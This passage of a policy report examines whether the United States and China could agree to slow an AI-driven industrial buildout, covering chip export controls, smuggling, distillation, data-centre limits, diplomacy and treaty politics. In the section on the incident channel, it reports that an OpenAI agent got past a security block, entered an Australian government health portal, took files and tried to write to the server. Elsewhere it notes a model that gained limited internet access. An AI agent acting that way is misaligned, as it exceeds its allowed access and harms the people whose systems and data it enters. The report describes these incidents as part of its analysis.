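The naval case also gives some reason to think China might accept second place. Japan wanted 70% as much tonnage as the United States or Britain and accepted 60%. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister saw that a limit would also shrink the American fleet, and that without one Japan would have to compete with a much richer country. Chinese leaders could reason in the same way if they expected to lose an unrestrained race. But Japan also got the freeze on Pacific bases it wanted, many of its officers resented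 the ratio, and it left the treaty once those officers had more influence. In *AI 2040*, China has a tenth as much compute as the United States before the deal, a far worse ratio than Japan's.

The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They also conclude that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, the United States and China might readily agree to stop third countries from building advanced AI long before they agreed to restrain themselves.

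Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The analogy also widens the range of ideas that people take seriously. For a few years after 1945, governments discussed handing atomic weapons to an international body, which would have sounded absurd a decade earlier. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for each part of their draft, but they claim only that such mechanisms are feasible, not that they are guaranteed to work for AI. The precedents cover registers, inspections, trade bans and production quotas, each used separately and for particular products. None involves rivals keeping a whole economy below the growth it could achieve.

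## Restrictions already in force: what chip controls and building bans have done to the pace

The closest thing to a limit on the AI buildout today is the set of US controls, in place since October 2022, on exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Partly as a result, Chinese companies own far less compute than American ones. Yet their best models are only months behind, and the world's stock of chips has kept growing fast. Some local governments have stopped or delayed data centres, and tariffs, safety rules and export licences affect robots. There is much less evidence about how these restrictions have changed growth.

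### Four years of changing chip controls

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, the first American chip controls covered chipmaking equipment or individual companies such as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In 2022 the Commerce Department began restricting every chip above certain performance limits.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China |
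| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and widens their scope |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January to May 2025 | It announces a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, then drops it |
| April to July 2025 | It requires licences for a popular Nvidia chip, the H20, then relents, and China restricts H20 imports itself |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | It allows sales of a faster chip, the H200, case by case, and China blocks them |
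| November 2026 | It tightens sales to data centres in other countries that Chinese companies might use |

Nvidia responded to the limits by designing chips just within them, much as navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit set by the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. DeepSeek used one of these chips, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

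The worldwide scheme of January 2025 would have come closest to a global system of chip permits. The Trump administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect and did not replace it (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

The H200 decision could have undone much of the policy. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so those exports would have provided more computing power than all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. But for part of this period Beijing itself restricted China's compute by telling companies not to buy H200s unless necessary. By late April Nvidia had not sold any, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*.

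### How much compute China has lost

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also gives 4% for 2026 and projects 2% for 2027, although it assumes Huawei will make more chips than Epoch AI estimates.

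American controls limit the speed and number of Huawei's chips. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. China also makes little high-bandwidth memory. Its firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before the controls of December 2024, and Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

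All these figures compare Huawei with Nvidia, which was already far ahead in 2022, rather than with what Huawei would have become without the controls. The case that the controls caused much of the gap depends on engineering evidence. That evidence is fairly strong, because a company that can't buy the best machines or enough memory can't easily make up for them with money. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and produces about a third as many working chips per batch.

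Asia Society points out that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, long before the controls, although some people argue that the controls backfired by pushing China to make its own. Eye on China puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41% in 2025, up from below 10% in 2020, though this percentage also rises when imports fall. Epoch AI thinks Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if China's memory makers expand very quickly, which would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

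Estimates of China's share of the world's compute vary with what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a calculation, based on customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented and smuggled chips and estimates the share at about an eighth, with high uncertainty.

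China has less compute than the United States partly because its companies spend less on chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. The analyst Kyle Chan also testified to a congressional committee that Chinese labs are short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. If a dollar had bought the same compute in both countries, China would have had a quarter of the American share, or 18% of the world's compute, instead of the 10% it got. By this crude estimate, the controls reduced China's compute by a bit less than half. The true effect could be larger, because Chinese companies would probably have spent more if they had been allowed to buy the best chips. It could also be smaller, because China's own import restrictions account for part of the shortfall.

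### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. This figure combines two estimates. The first adds up the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second is based on the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales.

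The main unknown is how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI assumes in its central estimate that they detect about a quarter of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion. Two alleged schemes, one involving servers made by Supermicro and the other a Singaporean company called Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the diverted computing power in the cases Epoch lists. Inspectors looking for smuggling on this scale should therefore watch large intermediaries first.

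Trade statistics suggest that smuggling continued in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At about a kilowatt for each H100 and its supporting equipment, that would be 1.5 million H100s, or the computing power of even more if many were newer chips. China also reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. The difference includes legal trade through third countries, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they went first. Servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia were priced at $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues infer from the price per server that many contained AI chips.

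Renting was simpler, because Chinese companies could legally use American chips in foreign data centres. Nobody knows how much computing capacity they actually rent, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%.

The Commerce Department tried to close this route on 16 November 2026. Chip exporters and data centres must now investigate who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences because officials think chips sold there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But Chinese companies can still build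 data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

According to Ansari, export controls work only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries and prevent renting, but the controls themselves don't give officials any of these abilities. A bill to prevent diversion, the Chip Security Act, was still going through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

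### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. More recent gaps look smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long after a closed model an equally good open-weight one, which anyone can download, appeared. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 175 days behind when it was released. This method compares release dates, so it misses any lead that American companies have in models they haven't released.

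A country can have much less compute and still be only months behind, because AI improves so quickly. Suppose that each year compute grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that their combined effect grows 7.5-fold. A country with the same algorithms and a fifth of the compute would then be less than ten months behind (ln 5/ln 7.5 = 0.8 years). The effect of the controls on models will therefore look modest when measured in months, even where their effect on chips is large.

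Chinese companies can also concentrate their compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China has enough for a few high-priority models, and that the shortage mainly limits how many companies can work at the frontier and how widely they can deploy their models. Deployment matters more to an industrial explosion than having the best model. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

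However, the shortage does not yet limit the number of robots. If each robot needed as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, Huawei's chips from 2026 alone could in theory control about 1.7 million robots, about a hundred times the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025.

### Training on American models' answers

Distillation, or training a small model on a large one's answers, is another way to catch up, because an answer that takes a lot of compute to produce can help train many models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale.

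*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries the findings of a November 2026 Reuters report, which examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve an Alibaba model. The documents show that training on American models' answers has spread from universities into industry. Beijing encourages the practice to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though the government documents contain no instruction for companies to copy American models.

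An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, and companies outside China also use it.

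Reuters' documents show that distillation is common, but counting them can't show how many months it saves. Distillation also can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for compute. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If a treaty stopped the leader from releasing better models, followers would soon have little left to gain from distillation, as in Gan's model of a follower that copies a paused leader.

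The United States has also tried to control access to models directly. In 2026 the government required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. It restored foreign access to the more widely used model on 1 July. A government can evidently stop the use of a closed model quickly, but it cannot do the same with an open model because copies already exist on other people's computers.

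Chinese companies fear the latest curbs, and experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the curbs to hurt in the short term but also to give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. Chinese analysts forecast much the same in a state newspaper article, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). It is too early for the figures to show any effect.

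### Slower in China, but hardly slower worldwide

If export controls bar Nvidia from selling a chip to China, it can sell the chip to another buyer. While chips are scarce, the controls therefore change who owns them more than how many exist. The amount of AI capacity added worldwide has continued to double about every nine months.

Controls on chipmaking tools can reduce the world total, because nobody else makes the chips that SMIC would have made. Even so, the effect is probably small. If Huawei could have produced five times as much computing power in 2026, its output and Nvidia's together would have been about 15% larger. In an industry that grows 2.5-fold a year, that is less than two months' growth. (This ignores other chip designers, whose output would make the percentage smaller still.)

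### Limits on data centres

Local limits on data centres also tend to move construction elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, largely because of their electricity use, and resumed on a small scale in 2022. Developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, where capacity rose from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than a gigawatt in 2024, counting planned sites. Johor also had cheaper land and power, so some of that growth would have happened without Singapore's moratorium.

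In Ireland, the grid operator largely stopped offering new connections to data centres around Dublin from early 2022. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports that data centres' electricity use still grew 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Centres that already had connections were still adding computers. The restriction may not have caused the slowdown, since growth rates often fall as an industry gets bigger, and these figures don't compare Ireland with anywhere else. A freeze on permits could take similarly long to affect the AI buildout if companies already held several years' worth.

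In the United States, Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of projects that opponents had blocked and $46 billion that they had delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. These totals give the announced value of whole projects, including those that were delayed by only a few months, and don't subtract what developers then built in another county. Developers often pursue several sites and expect to use only some, so blocking one project doesn't necessarily mean that fewer data centres get built.

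Waits for grid connections may slow data-centre construction more than moratoria do. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the utility Dominion said in 2024 that large new sites might wait up to seven years for power. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. The AI company xAI used gas turbines in Memphis and had 100,000 chips running there after about four months in 2024.

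These restrictions have had no visible effect on global chip sales, but sales figures include chips that buyers haven't installed. If unfinished buildings delayed installation, sales would fall only once customers cut their orders. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, so local rules have not slowed the leading projects much. The rules may have raised costs and slowed smaller projects, and nobody has a good estimate of how much would have been built without them.

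### Restrictions that affect robots

Robots contain many electric motors, most of which use rare-earth magnets. China makes the great majority of these magnets. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes China's controls on critical minerals and rare earths as a response to the American chip controls. In April 2025, shortly after large American tariff increases, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets containing them.

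China exported about 1,240 tonnes of magnets that May, according to its customs data, 74% less than a year earlier. Monthly exports had recovered to more than 6,000 tonnes by August as officials issued licences. Several car makers briefly stopped production, and Elon Musk said that the shortage was affecting Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. But Tesla was also having trouble with the robot's hands, and there seems to be no estimate of how much the controls reduced robot production.

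Magnet controls have probably prevented few robots from being built so far. If a humanoid needs three kilograms of magnets, even China's reduced exports in May contained enough for about 400,000 humanoids, far more than the world makes in a year. A company without a licence can still run out, and Chinese robot makers don't need an export licence. Magnet controls could therefore hold back American robots while helping Chinese ones, the opposite of what chip controls have done for compute.

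Tariffs are unlikely to slow the adoption of capable robots much. A 25% tariff would raise the price of Binder's $30,000 robot body to $37,500, and the robot would pay for itself in about eight weeks instead of six. Today's robots save far less money, so a tariff may deter more buyers now than it would later. The International Federation of Robotics reported that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000, 9% fewer than the year before. The 2025 tariffs can't have caused that decline because they came after it.

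Safety rules require barriers, speed limits or other precautions where industrial robots work near people. These rules are hard to apply to humanoids, because a two-legged robot falls over if an emergency switch cuts its power. This probably slows the introduction of humanoids into existing factories, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. The rules would slow it less in a fully automated plant, where there are no workers to protect.

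### What happens when some producers are free to grow

Producers that remained free to expand did much to weaken the American controls. Companies outside China kept making chips that smugglers could divert and building data centres that Chinese companies could rent, while American developers kept releasing models that others could learn from. Limits on both countries would reduce the supply of all three. In this respect, a mutual agreement could do more than export controls have done.

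Smuggling would be a different problem under an agreement. A worldwide cap on chip production would make chips scarcer, so a hidden chip would be worth more to its owner than it is now. Inspectors would at least have a legal right to look for it. American officials have no such right inside China, and Beijing does not treat the resale of restricted chips as a crime.

Chinese firms stockpiled enough memory in the last months of 2024 for one to two million Ascend chips, Huawei's AI processors. A treaty would probably give much longer notice than those firms had. Companies would have a strong incentive to buy chips and order factories before it entered into force, unless governments agreed to freeze purchases provisionally while they negotiated.

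Four years of controls may have made a production cap harder for China to accept. China has invested heavily in its own chip industry, partly because it can't depend on American supplies, and has turned down Nvidia's chips to protect that industry. A cap at current levels would preserve the disadvantage that the industry is supposed to end. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing models it has already trained.

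The United States and China could not slow expansion worldwide by limiting only their own data centres. About 18% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to other countries. If chip makers kept producing at the same rate and sold everything to those countries, their purchases would rise more than fivefold. They would struggle to find that much power and money at once, but much of the construction could still move there, as it moved from Singapore to Johor for cheap land and electricity. A limit on chip production would prevent this, but it would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

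## Governments, voters and companies: who supports a binding agreement and who does not

A worldwide limit on chip production would need cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but the United States and China would have to want it first. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had offered to limit chips, training or factories. In polls, majorities of Americans and Britons favour slowing AI down or restricting it, and the heads of some AI companies have also asked for limits. In the United States, this support has not yet led to a federal law limiting how fast AI can grow, or to a treaty.

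### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (卢, 2026), a report by Chinese state television, traces the present dialogue to these meetings. The dialogue restarted after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Beijing never presented these as talks about slowing AI development. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries needed to promote AI's development as well as improve its governance.

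The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In meetings before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel through which each country could warn the other of trouble. The American proposal covered AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

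Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for incidents. It also says both countries will call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Beijing's announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), includes the dialogue and the channel but still calls the technology artificial intelligence. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet at length.

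The summit left out most of what would make such a channel work. The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The announcements set no limits and provide for no inspections. Each government described the results in its own words, and neither used legally binding language.

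A recent accident shows why the definition matters. According to 卢, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data in June 2026 got past a security block, entered a government health portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed during a review in August and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September, nearly three months later. A government can pass on a warning only after a company has given it one, so if a similar agent had entered a Chinese ministry, the new channel would have carried no warning all summer.

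The incident channel resembles an early step in MIRI's sequence, but its warnings would come after something has gone wrong, while MIRI's would come before a training run starts.

The channel may not exist yet. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told Chinese television that he understood it was already running. On 10 November, Bessent said only that the United States and China had agreed to establish it. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the Shenzhen summit later that month would advance the dialogue.

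Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Korea Times had taken the White House's phrase to refer to this meeting. If the meeting counts as the round due by November, the deadline was met. If not, it was probably missed, because reports of the Shenzhen talks mention no separate session of officials, exchange of testing methods or rules for the channel.

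Accounts of the result differ. In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, while Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Bessent was more specific on American television the next day, saying the leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, but neither government's account mentions such guardrails.

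If Bessent is right, the two countries have extended the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. That would be valuable, but it would not slow industrial expansion. Bessent reported the promise orally, and the other country's published summary leaves it out.

The United States and China took six months to get from agreeing to talk to a possible understanding on military use. At the current pace, the AI capacity the world adds each quarter grows by almost 60% in six months. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business from Shenzhen is tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce.

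### What each government says it wants

Trump argues that regulation could let China overtake the United States. He describes AI as a race with one winner, and told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But at the APEC summit he also said that the technology, though "almost completely good," had bad elements that needed careful management.

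Trump then rejected regulation, though news reports differ on which kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The first wording would also rule out strict American laws, while the second is aimed at rules made abroad. He added that his government would not allow such regulation.

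His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken the same position after the September summit, supporting dialogue but writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reported that the United States also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Bessent sounds more flexible. He told his New York audience that the need to manage new risks will grow as the technology advances. But he also regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a mutual limit would put that lead at risk.

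China says it wants more international rules. In July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in September that there was a growing need for cooperation. But China objects strongly to limits that it thinks would keep it behind. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown that kept chip controls on China, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the plan and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that Chinese officials also accuse the United States of seeking to monopolise the AI industry.

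China supports rules to govern AI as its use spreads, but this does not mean it supports slower growth. At the summit where Trump rejected regulation, Xi called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other countries to use AI to upgrade their industries.

The US and Chinese governments agree most closely on human control. Xi has repeatedly asked for it, and Bessent wants human judgment "firmly in command". They could probably base a treaty on that phrase, but it might do almost nothing to slow industrial growth, because people could stay in command of ten million robots and still order them to build twenty million more.

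### Agreements among larger groups of countries

The first binding treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights and democracy, and to provide remedies when it doesn't. The United States signed it on the first day, under Biden, but signing alone did not bind it to those duties. China took no part in the negotiations.

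The convention sets no limit on compute, and a state could ratify it and still double its number of robots every year. Governments can leave out national security activities, and research on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities but have some choice about how to deal with private companies.

The United Nations has nearly universal membership but has chosen weaker measures than a binding agreement. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither covers military AI. The panel can assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and the dialogue cannot bind anyone. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, while 117 countries, including China, voted in favour.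 The Security Council, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed in September, could in principle impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto them.

The newest proposal comes from Britain. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

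G20 agreements are normally political statements, which members adopt by consensus. Within about a year, Washington would therefore have to accept at least some of the international AI rules it asked the G20 to avoid. Burnham could still get something useful, because disclosure of incidents fits what Bessent already supports. A compact could also supply the missing definition, though its four subjects don't include a limit on growth.

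The table sets these processes side by side.

| Process | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral dialogue and incident channel | None apparent | Taking part | Taking part |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify it | Signed in 2024 | Outside |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | Voted against the panel's members | Voted for them |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided, probably political | Opposes G20 rules on AI | No stated position on the compact |

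None of the four would restrict chips, data centres, robots or power stations.

### How the United States could bind itself

Under the American Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The 17 least populous states, which have about 7% of the country's people, elect that many senators, though those senators would never all vote together.

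The US Senate has been wary of treaties that limit American power or growth. In 1999 it rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. Two years earlier, before governments had finished negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, it voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The stated purpose of a treaty to slow an industrial explosion would be to reduce growth, at least in the short run, so its supporters would have to persuade senators that having no treaty would be worse.

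Since the 1930s, US presidents have made most of the country's international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. One way is to ask both houses of Congress to pass an ordinary law approving the agreement, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 with a temporary limit on Soviet and American missiles. Such a law needs a simple majority in each house, though in the Senate a bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate.

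A president can also make an agreement alone. Such an agreement binds the country internationally as a treaty does, but at home it can't override a law, authorize spending that Congress hasn't approved or give the government new powers over companies. Existing law lets a president restrict chip exports, but a cap on the chips that American firms buy at home, or on the factories they build, would almost certainly need new legislation.

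A limit that touches military AI would face a further obstacle. A 1961 law forbids the government to commit the country to a militarily significant limit on its armed forces or armaments without a treaty or congressional approval. Lawyers could dispute whether a data centre is an armament, and that uncertainty would give opponents grounds to sue or withhold money.

Even a treaty that passed the Senate might not last. In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty banning American and Soviet medium-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. In 2019 Trump withdrew from it without asking the Senate, on the grounds that Russia had broken it. The two-thirds rule therefore makes a treaty much harder to join but not much harder to leave. China would have to weigh a promise that the next president could cancel after whatever notice the treaty required, and those months of notice may be most of the assurance that ratification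 adds.

The Chinese procedure is simpler. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties and is very unlikely to refuse one that the party leadership has approved. The leadership could also reverse its decision just as easily and with less publicity.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Congress could also act alone. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill's definitions would cover systems already in use. Casar has since proposed a narrower ban, on AI that builds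 better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and again asked for a pause.

The bill has not become law and probably won't under this president, who could veto it. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, which is harder than ratifying a treaty.

Binder's objection to acting alone applies to a ban of this kind, since it would restrict American companies but not Chinese ones. But the ban could still make an agreement more likely. The treaty drafts by MIRI and Aguirre both need national laws to enforce them, and a country that has already passed one can make a more believable offer. That country also gives up some of its bargaining power, because China might wait to see whether the Americans stop without an agreement.

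The narrower ban may be more likely to be adopted, and it could delay an industrial explosion as much as the broader one. But like a ban on training, it would have to come before models could control robots well.

### Companies that ask for limits and companies that fight them

In September, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. He wrote that controlling the pace of AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed development that month and said that competitive pressure from other American firms should never justify recklessness. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days after one gained limited internet access, and its leaders later proposed industry-wide limits on capability.

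These statements probably reflect real worry, since at the least they invite difficult questions from investors. Both men want limits on how capable models become and how quickly, but neither limit would stop companies from buying chips for models they already have. Slower progress on frontier models would also give existing models longer to earn back their cost.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment on responsible frontier development with Trump at the White House, according to 卢. Promises between a government and its own companies create no duty towards China. They may also reduce the pressure for a treaty, since a president can cite them as evidence that he is addressing the danger.

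The industry spends heavily on politics. OpenSecrets, which tracks American political money, counted 648 companies lobbying the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that supports candidates who oppose strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

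Spending is a poor measure of influence. Several large technology investors wanted a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025. But companies find it easier to block a law than to get one passed, and opponents of a treaty only need to block it.

People who have never lobbied also have a stake in the buildout, because it contributes to American economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software supplied 92% of that growth in the first half of 2025. His figure overstates the dependence because it doesn't subtract imports, which make up much of the equipment, but even half that share would make a president nervous about a cap.

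Share prices react to measures much weaker than a treaty. On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 5.5%. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The election's effect can't be separated from the other causes, but even the prospect of slower building permits worried investors.

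A fall in share prices could weaken or strengthen government support for a chip cap. A government whose citizens' pensions have lost value may reject a cap for fear of doing more economic damage. But if the boom ended by itself, a cap set at the lower level would cost companies little. Similarly, the ships that governments gave up under the Washington Naval Treaty were mostly ones they could no longer afford.

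A production cap would not hurt every company. Scarce chips sell for more, so a manufacturer might earn as much from selling fewer, and a cloud company that already owned a million could charge more to rent them out. The clear losers would be firms that make chipmaking equipment, start-ups with no chips of their own and anyone planning to sell robots in large numbers. The big chemical companies came to support the Montreal Protocol once they expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs. A treaty that gave quotas to existing chip owners might win over some of its strongest opponents, though voters may not like it.

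### What people tell pollsters

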